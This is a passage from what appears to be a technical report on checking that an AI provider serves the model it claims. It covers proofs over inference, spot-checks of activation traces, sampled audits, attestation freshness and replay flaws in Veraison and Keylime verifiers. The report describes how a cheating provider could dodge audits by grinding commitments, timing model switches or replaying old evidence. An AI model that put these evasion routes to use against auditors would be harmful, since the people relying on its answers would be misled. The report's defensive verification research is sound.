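The nearly 8,000-fold difference between the last two rows of the table doesn't measure progress. Polyhedra's company page, *zkPyTorch*, and the preprint on the same system by Xie, Lu and colleagues both give roughly 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a single CPU thread. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an August 2026 comparison of published claims, notes that the preprint describes no experimental set-up and has not appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the preprint gives 2.2 seconds per image and the company page 6.3, so the two must describe different versions or conditions. It is unclear which version or conditions produced the 150-second figure.

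In August 2026, the start-up Attestable published a claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 with a single 16K-token sequence, or 77 with a batch of four 4K-token sequences. The company calls these alpha results. Like other provers, its prover rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications to whole numbers. noze reports that the company names no proof system, publishes no security analysis and, as of 12 August, had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. Xia and colleagues label the figure a vendor's claim without peer review.

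One figure comes from a single processor core and the other from a data-centre GPU, with different models and apparently different text lengths. Attestable's claim is better compared with the results of other recent provers on GPUs. For a model with 31 billion parameters, 53 tokens a second is about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to the figures for Sable and FlashProve. That makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

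Even at that speed, the service in the earlier examples would need about 190 H100s just to prove every answer, at 50 answers a second and 200 tokens each. It would need more if the proofs also had to cover the questions or if short answers took longer per token to prove. With zkLLM and a 13-billion-parameter model, it would need about 3,900 A100s.

### Opening random paths through a computation

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check. They call the list of all the activations in one inference, meaning the values that the model's neurons take, its execution trace. The check works as follows:

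1. After training, someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment to the whole trace.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge.
4. The challenge picks a neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
5. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them.
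6. The verifier checks that the openings match the commitments and that each activation follows from its inputs.

The last check is the equation

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i)

where a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_ij the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and φ the model's non-linear function. The provider commits before it knows the path, so it can't prepare a few correct values for the occasion.

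Two related models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers, so checking one random neuron there, though simpler than checking a path, would tend to pass. A path runs through the late layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at the question the doctor asked.

On Llama 2 7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for zkLLM's proof on the same machine. Each opening took another 0.007 milliseconds, and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights. So a provider with a secret model could not give these proofs to customers, though it might show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

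The security argument depends on an assumption called trace separation: if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their traces must also differ by some minimum amount, except with a small probability ε_sep. If the path test misses such a difference with probability at most ε_tst, a provider that runs another model and submits that model's honest trace goes undetected with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. Nobody has proved that real models satisfy the assumption, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They took activations from one model, computed the next value with the audited model's weights, and measured how far it was from what it should be. For two image classifiers, the smallest average difference over 176,100 paths was 0.070. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the base version it came from, the average difference on 25 text sequences rose from 0.013 in the first block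 of layers to 0.267 in the last.

The test distinguished these models on every path tried. Because of rounding, the equation will not hold exactly even for an honest provider, so a usable test needs a tolerance larger than the rounding error and smaller than the difference between models. A compressed copy of the audited model would probably be much closer to the original than the base model is to the chat model, but this experiment did not measure how close.

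A provider could also forge a trace. In one attack, an optimiser searched for activations that would reproduce the model's output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the average difference never fell below 0.373. This failure is weak evidence that a better attack would fail, because the forgery seems to have done worse than the base model's own undisguised trace, which had a median difference of about 0.105. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

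Anchuri and colleagues show that if a provider who can tamper in any way changes a single neuron in a layer of N neurons, a random path finds that neuron with probability at most 1/N. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of detection. The method is therefore much better at catching a provider that runs another model to save money than one that wants to change a particular answer.

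The provider also has to keep its traces until the challenge arrives. The trace in the timing test has 192 tables of 64 by 4,096 values, about 100 MB at two bytes per value. At 180,000 answers an hour, the traces take up 18 TB an hour. Recomputing a trace later would save storage, but a second run may round differently, and the new trace would then not match the commitment.

### Recomputing activations and tokens

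A verifier that has the weights can check an output by running the model again. This takes less GPU time than the original inference because the answer already exists, so all its tokens can go through the model in one pass. The verifier still needs something to compare the result with, and it can't require an exact match. A GPU adds up long lists of rounded numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch. Different orders give slightly different rounding, which can change the answer when two candidate words are almost equally likely.

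*TOPLOC* (2025) compares activations instead of words. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts small deviations. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing that layer in full takes 8,192 bytes per token, or 262 kB for 32 tokens. The polynomial takes about 256 bytes, roughly a thousandth as much, if each coefficient takes two bytes. Unlike SVIP, an earlier method, TOPLOC doesn't need a specially trained detection model for each language model.

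*DiFR* describes one method for checking tokens and another for checking activations. The token method reruns the model with the same random seed and measures how much the provider's tokens differ from the expected ones. It needs no extra data from the provider, but it gives only one result for each batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. At 200 tokens an answer, a batch covers 25 to 50 answers, so the doctor's answer about two drugs gets no result of its own. The activation method can detect minor compression of the weights from as little as one token.

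In both papers, the verifier must have the model's weights and see the full question. Song notes that the verifier also needs the sampling seed and any hidden system prompt. The hospital doesn't have a proprietary model's weights, so an auditor would have to check the outputs and would see the doctor's questions, which might include patients' details.

The tolerance determines how often an honest provider fails and how much a dishonest one can cheat undetected. Song sets it from stated limits on the rounding error of each operation, rather than from typical errors observed in tests. To test whether real hardware stays within those limits, Song ran about 3.8 million checks on five models and had no false alarms. That is too few checks to show that an honest provider would fail on fewer than about one answer in a million, which is the goal. If the checks were independent, 3.8 million successes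 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about one in 1.3 million per check. At that rate, an answer with 315 checks could still fail about once in 4,000 times.

A verifier can check an inference by having two providers run it and recomputing only the first step on which they disagree. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which the providers compare their traces at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half in which they first diverge, and so on. For a computation with a billion steps, about 30 comparisons find the first disputed step. The method works if at least one provider is honest, but both must use software that rounds identically, or they will disagree even when both are honest. It is hard to arrange a second provider for a proprietary model, which normally has only one.

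### Committing to every answer and checking a sample

A provider can commit to every answer and prove only a few of them. For example, it might hash each question and answer together with the commitment to the trace, collect an hour of hashes in a tree, and send the root to the auditor. The root commits the provider to all 180,000 answers from that hour. The auditor then picks some at random, and the provider has to prove those answers, open their traces, or hand over what the auditor needs to rerun them. Committing to a trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, so at 50 answers per second the commitments take 0.29 seconds of work per second, which is practical for every inference.

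If a share s of the answers is false and the auditor checks m of them, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

Here an answer is false if the audited model did not produce it under the agreed settings. Each check misses with probability 1 − s, and the auditor finds nothing only if all m checks miss. With s = 1% and m = 300, the chance of detection is 95%. (Drawing without repetition makes it slightly higher.)

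| Share of false answers | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 300 checks work about as well for 18 million answers as for 180,000. At the speed that Attestable claims, one H100 could prove 300 answers of 200 tokens in about 19 minutes, whereas proving all 180,000 would keep 190 of these GPUs busy for about an hour.

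Sampling can also catch the provider in the earlier example that timed its switches to a 12-minute attestation schedule. Two-thirds of its answers were false, so a sample of three would expose it with 96% probability. Knowing the schedule no longer helps the provider, because it must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

If all 300 answers pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers were false. There could still be almost 1,800 false answers in that hour. The clean result doesn't certify the doctor's answer unless that answer was in the sample. The chance of that was 1 in 600, so a provider that falsified only this answer would very probably go undetected. If a life depends on the answer, the hospital would need a proof of that answer or an attested machine.

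The formula assumes that each check is always right. If a check recognises a false answer with probability p, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − s·p)^m. With s = 1%, m = 300 and p = 50%, it is 78%. False alarms cause more trouble. If one honest answer in a thousand fails the check because of rounding, an honest provider will have at least one failure in 26% of its 300-answer audits. The auditor therefore could not treat a single failure as proof of cheating, and would have to count failures or follow up each one with a stricter check.

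### Why the commitment has to come first

If an auditor announces in advance which requests it will check, the provider can pass every check by answering those requests with the audited model and all others with a cheaper one.

Selecting the questions to check after the answers are out isn't enough if the provider has not yet committed to a record of those answers. The provider could rerun the selected questions with the audited model and submit the new results as its record. The hospital might notice that the recorded text differs from what the doctor received, but an auditor who never saw the original text could not.

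The provider must not be able to influence the selection either. Many protocols derive the random choice from a hash of the commitment, which saves a message but lets the provider see which parts will be checked before submitting the commitment. If those parts include a false one, the provider can change the commitment slightly and try again. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With 1% false answers and 300 checks, each commitment has a 95% chance of being caught, but this would give almost no protection, because at that speed the provider would need only about a quarter of a second on average to find a commitment that passes.

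The proposed remedy is a challenge from outside, such as a fresh random number from the auditor or from a public source of randomness that publishes at a set time. Someone independent also has to record that the provider submitted exactly one commitment before the challenge. Otherwise, the provider could register a thousand commitments beforehand and pick one that passes once the challenge is known. The auditor must also count a missing proof as a failed check, because a provider might claim to have lost the record when the challenge selects a false answer.

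Song instead allows samples to be selected by hash in one mode, and takes so many that retrying is very unlikely to help a cheater. Each sample has at least a one-in-two chance of catching the level of cheating the design targets. The chance of escaping 105 samples is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and at most 2⁻⁴¹ over 2⁶⁴ attempts. The design uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of checks, or 315 in total. With a challenge from outside, a lower security target and fewer permitted attempts, 153 are enough.

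### Checking a part of every answer

In these last two designs, the samples are parts of a single inference rather than whole answers. Lim and Yong divide the model into chunks of consecutive operations. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks and must prove the chunks that the challenge selects. It also always proves the first and last chunks, to tie the computation to the question and answer.

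For TinyLlama with room for eight tokens, committing to all the boundaries and proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds. Proving only the first chunk, the last chunk and five random ones reduced the total to 277 seconds. For Llama 2 70B, Lim and Yong proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Running the whole-number version of the model took 97.4% of the total time, which implies about 13 hours, again for at most eight tokens.

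The chance of detection depends on how many chunks are false. If the provider runs a different model and submits its trace, nearly every chunk will be inconsistent with the audited weights, so checking one random chunk will almost certainly reveal the substitution. If only one chunk is false, the 70B test would have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. If the provider repeats that one-chunk change in every answer, 37 independent audits give a 50% chance of detection and 160 give 95%.

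Lim and Yong also put 12 short requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188 for separate proofs. But these audits have to be independent, and the 12 requests share one random selection, so they count as one audit.

With its default settings, Song's test is designed to guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song accepts this because common ways of saving money affect far more than half. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the computation wrong, and so does compressing all the weights if the test also counts the operations that feed into a bad result. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving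 work.

An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to decide what kind of cheating it expects. Checking a few chunks of every answer will expose a provider that sometimes switches to a cheaper model, and will show which answers were affected. It would probably miss a small change to one layer, such as an adapter that alters what the model says about a particular drug. Checking whole answers would be a better way to find that, even if the budget covers only a few hundred.

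## Experiments: what happens when a system acts on an old attestation

An auditor who samples answers finds a false one only after the hospital has received it. That may be too late if software acts on the answer at once. Suppose the hospital's AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software, changes a patient's prescription on an outside company's server. Rejecting the server's attestation an hour later won't undo the change. The hospital needs to know the server's state when the agent's request arrives.

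### Attesting a server just before a tool call

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the server at that moment. Agents often use outside software, known as tools, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A remote server can use OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online services, to decide whether an agent may call it, but OAuth gives the agent no evidence about what the server is running. In the paper's example, an agent has permission to update a support ticket. Before the update arrives, the provider rolls the server back to a version with a security hole, and the permission remains valid.

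For a risky call, ACLE-MCP adds three steps:

1. A verifier checks an attestation of the server that should handle the call and signs a result with a time and an expiry date.
2. A separate service combines this result with the agent's OAuth permission into a lease, a short-lived permit for one operation by one sender on one server.
3. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease and the age of the result immediately before the tool runs.

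When to attest depends on the risk of the call. Low-risk reads can use OAuth alone, and medium-risk calls can reuse a recent attestation result. High-risk calls need a newer result and may need a single-use lease.

The provider, or the platform it uses, controls the gate. ACLE-MCP can therefore protect the hospital if someone compromises the provider's application, but not if the provider itself cheats by sending calls around the gate.

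Ding and colleagues compared five modes in a simulated agent test with four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of attack, each repeated ten times. Every mode let all the harmless tasks through. The last column gives the time within which 95% of normal requests finished.

| Mode | What it checks | Attacks blocked | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | Permission to call the server | 0% | 12.20 ms |
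| Attestation at connection | Permission, and the server's state when the connection opens | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful least privilege | The tool, the object and the order of calls, without attestation | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived permit with limits on the request, without attestation | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | Permission, a recent attestation and the limits on the request | 100% | 15.34 ms |

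The 0% result for attestation at connection is weak evidence about the effect of an attestation's age, because most of the six attacks misuse a permission, for example by calling the wrong tool or repeating a step. A mode without any attestation blocked five of the six. Even an attestation made a millisecond before the call would not by itself stop an agent from calling the wrong tool. Ding and colleagues report that connection-time attestation also let through attacks that concern the server's state, such as swapping the server after the check, because nothing ties the earlier check to the later call.

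The 95th-percentile latency was 3.14 milliseconds (25.7%) higher with ACLE-MCP than with OAuth alone. Each latency was measured over 40 requests, so the slowest two or three largely determine it. Two modes that check more than OAuth alone does were faster, which suggests that chance affected the results by at least a millisecond.

The main experiments also used simulated attestation, so the 3.14 milliseconds include no work by real attestation hardware. Jin and colleagues found that generating one attestation on Amazon's Nitro took 97.8 milliseconds, about 31 times as long. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues replaced the simulated evidence with signed evidence from an emulated TPM. The test showed that the parts work together, but they did not use it to measure hardware performance.

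### How old a result the gate accepts

Another experiment isolates the effect of an attestation's age. Ding and colleagues ran 24 scenarios with 10 random seeds each and removed one part of the system at a time. The runs included 190 attacks that the system should block and 30 harmless requests.

The complete system blocked all 190 attacks. Without its freshness checks it missed 20, which lowered the blocking rate to 89.47%. The missed attacks either changed the server after the check or reused an old result. Twenty misses would result if one scenario of each kind succeeded in all ten runs. The 89.47% therefore mostly reflects how many attacks in the set did not rely on old evidence. If half of them had, removing the same checks would have lowered the rate to 50%.

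The researchers then varied the freshness window, which is the maximum age at which the gate accepts a result. They measured how often the gate blocked TOCTOU attacks, in which the server changes between the check and the call.

| Freshness window | TOCTOU attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 100% |
| 500 ms | 60% |
| 5,000 ms | 0% |

With a 50-millisecond window, the gate called the verifier 10.2 times on average, and wider windows reduced the verifier's load. Stored results met about half of the gate's requests, so without storage it would have needed about 21 calls. In the ablation experiment, turning off storage raised the total over ten seeds from 27 calls to 210, or 21 per seed, which agrees with this estimate. The system blocked the same attacks either way, but 95th-percentile latency was 7.4% higher without storage.

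A freshness window limits how old an attestation can be but doesn't detect changes to the server. In one latency test, Ding and colleagues delayed the call by 350 milliseconds and set the limit at 200 milliseconds. The gate refused the call because the result was too old, and it would have done the same if the server hadn't changed. If age alone decided the results in the table, the evidence was more than 500 milliseconds old in 60% of the attacks and never more than five seconds old. In that case, the percentages reflect the delays in the test, and faster attackers would get through more often.

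If a model service gives 50 answers a second, a change could put at most two or three answers at risk with a 50-millisecond window, 250 with a five-second window, and 180,000 with hourly checks. These figures hold only if each new attestation result is based on a new measurement, not on an old hash signed again.

Very short windows may also be impractical on real hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed 0.75 seconds to produce evidence on a TDX server with an H100. If a 500-millisecond window started when the server began producing evidence, it would expire before the verifier received the evidence. If it started when the verifier signed its result, the window would be workable, but every call that needed a new result would wait at least 0.75 seconds.

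In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested checks that ran on a timer. The median delay in detecting an attack was 0.5 seconds with a one-second interval and 5 seconds with a ten-second interval. These delays are half the interval, as in the λT/2 formula, because the researchers started each attack midway between checks. Lengthening the interval from one second to ten reduced the verifier's processor load from 0.039% to 0.0039%.

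Tests like these show that an attacker can exploit the gap in a prototype, but not how often this happens in a real service, because the researchers stage every attack themselves. The earlier formula for the best interval depends on that frequency, *r*, which a provider would have to get from its own records of changes and incidents.

### A late decision that looks like a stale one

A limit on the age of evidence can conflict with a deadline for the decision. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* examines this conflict using the example of an emergency vehicle requesting a green light. A roadside computer decides whether to grant the request. The attestation covers that computer because an attacker who altered its software could change its decisions.

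The researchers simulated the vehicle and the junction in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used real hardware for the rest. An ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, replaced the vehicle's on-board unit. The roadside computer ran Linux with a TPM 2.0 chip, file measurement and Keylime. Keylime attested the computer every two seconds and tolerated a gap of up to ten seconds.

The system applies separate limits to the lateness of the decision and the age of the evidence:

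response margin = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin = F_max − (t_d − t_a)

The request arrives at t_r, the decision comes at t_d, and the evidence dates from t_a. D is the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction (distance divided by speed), and F_max is the maximum evidence age the system accepts. The system grants the request only if the integrity check passes and neither margin is negative. If it refuses, it reports the first problem it finds, checking for tampering, then stale evidence, then lateness.

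Suppose the vehicle is 20 metres away and travelling at 110 km/h. It will arrive in 654.5 milliseconds. The slowest decision the researchers measured under heavy network traffic took 656.2 milliseconds, which would be 1.7 milliseconds too late. Suppose also that the last attestation took place one second before the request and that F_max equals the deadline, as it did in the study:

response margin = 654.5 − 656.2 = −1.7 ms

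freshness margin = 654.5 − 1,656.2 = −1,001.7 ms

Both margins are negative, so the system reports stale evidence. But the decision itself was too slow. Even an attestation made at the instant of the request would have been 656.2 milliseconds old at the decision, and the system would still have reported it as stale. An engineer who read the log might keep shortening the attestation interval without discovering this.

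| When the evidence was made | F_max | Age at the decision | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second before the request | 654.5 ms | 1,656.2 ms | Stale |
| At the request | 654.5 ms | 656.2 ms | Stale |
| 1 second before the request | 3,000 ms | 1,656.2 ms | Late |
| 600 ms after the request | 654.5 ms | 56.2 ms | Late |

The same thing happens whenever a system uses periodic evidence and F_max is no greater than D. Periodic evidence is at least as old as the requester's wait, so if the wait exceeds D, the age exceeds F_max too. As the last two rows show, a system can avoid this by accepting older evidence or by producing evidence on request.

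The researchers proved this result but did not observe it on their equipment. They based their calculations on 50 runs without heavy traffic. The slowest decision in those runs took 624.2 milliseconds, so none would have missed even the tightest deadline they considered. The 656.2 millisecond figure comes from a separate set of seven runs.

The mix-up could also occur in a model service. If the hospital wants answers within ten seconds, accepts evidence up to five seconds old, and uses a provider that attests on a timer, software that checks the evidence's age first would label every late answer as stale.

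The study also calculates how far away the vehicle must be when it makes its request, under the same rule that F_max equals the deadline. If *v* is the speed, *Q* the time within which 95% of decisions finish and *A* the age of the evidence at the request, the minimum distance is

d = v × (Q + A)

The measured *Q* was 559.2 milliseconds. At 110 km/h, the vehicle needs 17.1 metres with new evidence, 78.2 metres with evidence two seconds old, and 322.6 metres with evidence ten seconds old.

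The researchers applied this calculation to 60 combinations of distance, speed and position within the attestation interval. With attestation every half second, 54 combinations met the limits, compared with 46 at the configured two seconds and 24 at ten seconds. When every decision took five times as long at the two-second interval, 27 combinations met the limits. Lengthening the interval to ten seconds thus reduced the number slightly more than the fivefold slowdown did, and an operator can change the interval in the settings without buying faster hardware.

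These counts depend heavily on F_max. A vehicle close to the junction has a short deadline, so the rule requires very recent evidence, although being closer doesn't make the roadside computer more likely to have changed. With a fixed limit of, say, 12 seconds, evidence from a ten-second schedule would pass at many more of the 60 points.

On the real equipment, the researchers confirmed that the system refuses an unregistered vehicle unit and that Keylime detects an altered file on the roadside computer at the next measurement. But Keylime's verifier and the software that acts on its result also ran on that computer. An attacker who took over the computer could ignore the result, just as a dishonest model provider could if it ran the verifier the hospital relied on. The researchers suggest moving the verifier to a separate machine or letting the traffic signal obtain the result itself.

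### Nonces that the verifier doesn't compare

To enforce any age limit, the verifier must distinguish new evidence from old. A nonce allows this only if the verifier compares the nonce in the signed evidence with the one it sent. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that part of a widely available verifier left out this comparison.

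Project Veraison is an open-source verifier built on the roles in RFC 9334. It has a separate module, called a scheme, for each type of evidence. The main program generates a nonce for each session, and the scheme appraises the evidence. Both reference schemes for TPMs checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce in the evidence with the session's nonce. Evidence from an earlier session could therefore pass in a new one. The verifier also copied the new session's nonce into its signed result, so the result looked fresh.

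If the hospital's verifier had this gap, asking for an attestation with every answer wouldn't help, since a provider that had switched models could send the same saved evidence each time.

Sokolov demonstrated the gap in one of the two schemes by running it and found the gap in the other by reading its code. Three schemes for other hardware, two for Arm and one for AMD, compare the nonces. The demonstration used an emulated TPM, but this hardly weakens the finding, because the missing comparison is in the verifier's software. In an earlier experiment, described in Sokolov's companion paper *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a simpler verifier that compared the nonces rejected replayed evidence as expired.

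The repaired scheme passes the nonce from the evidence to the verifier's rules, and a new rule rejects the evidence if that nonce differs from the session's. When Sokolov submitted the same evidence twice after this repair, the verifier accepted it in its original session and rejected it in a later one.

Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that passes the nonce along and adds tests for replayed evidence, and a maintainer approved it. According to Sokolov, the change doesn't include the rule that compares the nonces, so an operator would presumably have to add one.

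A verifier also needs nonces that nobody can predict. OSV's *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes two Keylime releases that used the same nonce every time. An attacker with full control of a machine could collect valid evidence, alter the software, and then submit the old evidence. The entry estimates that this could hide the change for roughly 8 to 33 minutes at the default settings. It doesn't report any attacks. Keylime's developers restored random nonces in version 7.14.2. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* adds that the flaw affects only the push mode, in which the monitored machine submits its evidence to the verifier.

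More frequent attestation would have used up the attacker's stored evidence sooner, but according to the OSV entry, it would not have prevented the attack.

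## Deployed services: how often they attest and how often they change

Companies that attest their commercial language models mostly do it when a customer connects. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, compared the published designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a start-up that hosts open models in TEEs. In the pattern they share, the customer's software checks the TEE's attestation when a session starts, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The companies also have to publish a log of their releases or let outsiders audit the source code, so that customers can find out which software a hash belongs to.

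These services use attestation to convince people that no employee can read their messages, so customers need the evidence before they send anything. But a hospital that wants to know which model wrote an answer needs evidence that still holds when the answer arrives. For that purpose, a check at the start of a session is only as reliable as the isolation maintained during the rest of the session.

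Two smaller hosts, Prem and Phala, provide attestations on request. Prem's attestation server runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and the code that checks its reports runs on the customer's device. A hospital could request an attestation from such a host once a month, or before every question if it accepts the delay.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of 22 May 2026. None of the four offered inference in an attested TEE through its API, and none issued a certificate with each answer.

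| Service | When the customer can get evidence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Before the device encrypts a request | All code on the server |
| WhatsApp Private Processing, Google Private AI Compute | Start of a session | The software in the TEE |
| Tinfoil | Start of a session | The software, a configuration file and the GPU's own attestation |
| Prem | On request | The CPU (AMD or Intel) and the NVIDIA GPU |
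| Phala | On request | The TEE that runs the customer's application |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Vertex AI and Bedrock APIs | Never, as of May 2026 | Nothing |

### Apple's servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's launch description from 2024, explains how an iPhone uses the evidence:

1. The phone asks Apple's load balancer for servers and gets a small subset that are probably free.
2. It compares each server's attested measurements with a public, append-only log of Apple's software releases.
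3. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.
4. One of them decrypts the request with a key that its security chip never releases, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The launch description gives no maximum age for an attestation and mentions no signature on the answer. The phone's owner can still reasonably infer where an answer came from. Only a server that passed the check could read the question, so an answer that addresses it came from one of those servers or from a machine to which the measured software forwarded the question. But the owner has no evidence to show an auditor afterwards.

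Apple therefore relies on the two assumptions that make one start-up attestation enough: that isolation holds and that nothing enters the server unmeasured. To support both, Apple restricts each server to code it has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can extend the list of approved code while the machine is running. The servers have no remote shell or debugger, and the model files have the same integrity protection as the operating system.

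Apple's security guide may describe an exception. Its contents page, as copied by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, lists a chapter on settings and downloaded assets that control a server's behaviour between restarts. A start-up hash alone would not reflect a later change to such a setting. Either the server has to record each change in its evidence, or the measured code has to limit the permitted values so tightly that none of them matters.

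Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging its hash, or once the relevant update is available if that is sooner. Until then, phones may accept a new attestation for a release that no outside researcher has examined. Logging the hash early still has some value, because Apple can't later remove the entry or substitute a different image without someone noticing.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA GPUs. There, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. This addresses the attack described earlier, in which a malformed request takes over the model server and copies its private key. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) also identifies the private key as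 the weak point of attested connections. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had them all.

### Settings outside the measurement

Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely way for such a service to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's design. Feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments can all change what a program does without changing its hash.

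Tinfoil's design deals with this by including a configuration file in the launch measurement. The first program to run enforces that file, collects the GPU's attestation, and adds the result to the evidence the CPU signs. If the configuration names the model, the hospital's verifier can then reject a server that runs the right software with the wrong settings. The verifier would still depend on the measured software to prevent changes to those settings after start-up.

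A hash of the weights can have another gap besides the compression after loading described earlier. Gloria Z warns that a poorly specified scheme could give two different models the same hash, even if nobody breaks the hash function. This could happen if the scheme leaves out how the values fit together, perhaps to keep the architecture secret.

### Signatures without attestation

Ansari attributes the missing attestations at the large providers to product decisions, since the hardware and software are already on sale. Google rents out confidential virtual machines with an attestation service, Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, and NVIDIA documents a confidential mode for its H100 and B200 chips. Apple's expansion into Google's data centres supports this view. Google is helping Apple run attested inference there, with models built on the technology behind Gemini, yet in May a hospital that called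 Gemini through Vertex AI couldn't get an attestation.

The survey excludes Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that it mostly repackages OpenAI's models with business controls. Microsoft's confidential inference service, mentioned at the start, therefore doesn't contradict the survey's result, but it makes "no large provider" too strong a conclusion.

Anthropic and Google sign part of what their models produce. Anthropic's API attaches a signature to the blocks of text in which Claude reasons before answering, and Gemini 3 has a similar field. If the customer's software sends the reasoning back with a later question, the provider can recognise it as its own. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the later request if a required signature is missing. These signatures are meant to keep a conversation intact, and outsiders can't use them to establish where the text came from, including which weights produced it.

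Ansari expects that providers could offer attested inference within two to three years if a regulator required it, but puts certificates for individual outputs five to ten years away. The second estimate looks pessimistic, because Chantasantitam and colleagues have already attested single answers from an eight-billion-parameter model on a GPU, and a software signature takes a few milliseconds at most. Providers still lack a finished format and a reason to adopt it, but it isn't obvious that either would take five years. Ansari's ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and disagreed, by one step, on two.

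The survey is more convincing about which adversaries such certificates would stop. Ansari considers 12 kinds, from ordinary users to states that run models themselves, and finds that certificates for individual outputs are partly adequate against six and fully adequate against none. Attested inference in general is adequate against two. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that deploys the model.

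### Two seconds or half an hour

Designers in other fields have chosen attestation intervals from two seconds to an hour, with little guidance. *ESAU*, which covers large fleets of small connected devices, found no practical standard in the research it consulted. It rejects Keylime's two-second default as hard to achieve over slow networks and settles on 30 minutes to an hour. A model service producing 50 answers a second would produce 100 between attestations at a two-second interval and 90,000 at a 30-minute interval.

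The researchers' timings don't explain the 30-minute figure. A single attestation took 0.53 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In a simulation with 100,000 such devices, a complete round took between 1.7 and 3.2 seconds, depending on how the devices passed messages. Half an hour is more than 500 times as long as the slowest of these rounds. Communication may well be slower on a real network, but probably not by that much, and the paper gives no calculation that leads to 30 minutes.

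Between attestations, each device reads its own TPM registers every two to five seconds and alerts the verifier if a value has changed. This would catch an engineer's mistake quickly, but an attacker who controls the device's software could suppress the alert. The changed value would still be in the register at the next remote attestation unless the device had restarted.

As a further safeguard in *ESAU*, the TPM stores a secret that the device needs to compute a new session key, and releases it only if the registers have their expected values. A model provider could lock its receipt-signing key in the same way. If loading another model changed a register, the server could no longer obtain the key.

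This would work only if the server discarded the key and requested it again at intervals, since a key already in memory stays usable. On the Raspberry Pi, the TPM took 0.53 seconds to release the secret. A server with a similar chip couldn't request the key 50 times a second, but could easily do so once a minute. The check would then happen on the server itself, with no outside request for the provider to hold back. If the provider also controlled the software, something would have to prevent it from keeping a copy of the key.

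Gloria Z argues that the response to a newly discovered flaw in a processor's firmware should not wait for the next scheduled check. The hospital could respond without contacting the provider. The attestation it already has includes the firmware version, so it would only need to appraise that evidence again under the new rules.

### Testing public APIs from outside

The right attestation interval depends on how often the served model changes, which is the rate *r* in the earlier formula. Few providers publish that rate, but customers can test for changes by comparing outputs.

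*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared open models hosted by several companies with Meta's published weights. The researchers ran the weights themselves and sent the same prompts to their own copy and to each company's API. They then used a statistical test to estimate whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test compares the text of the answers directly, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

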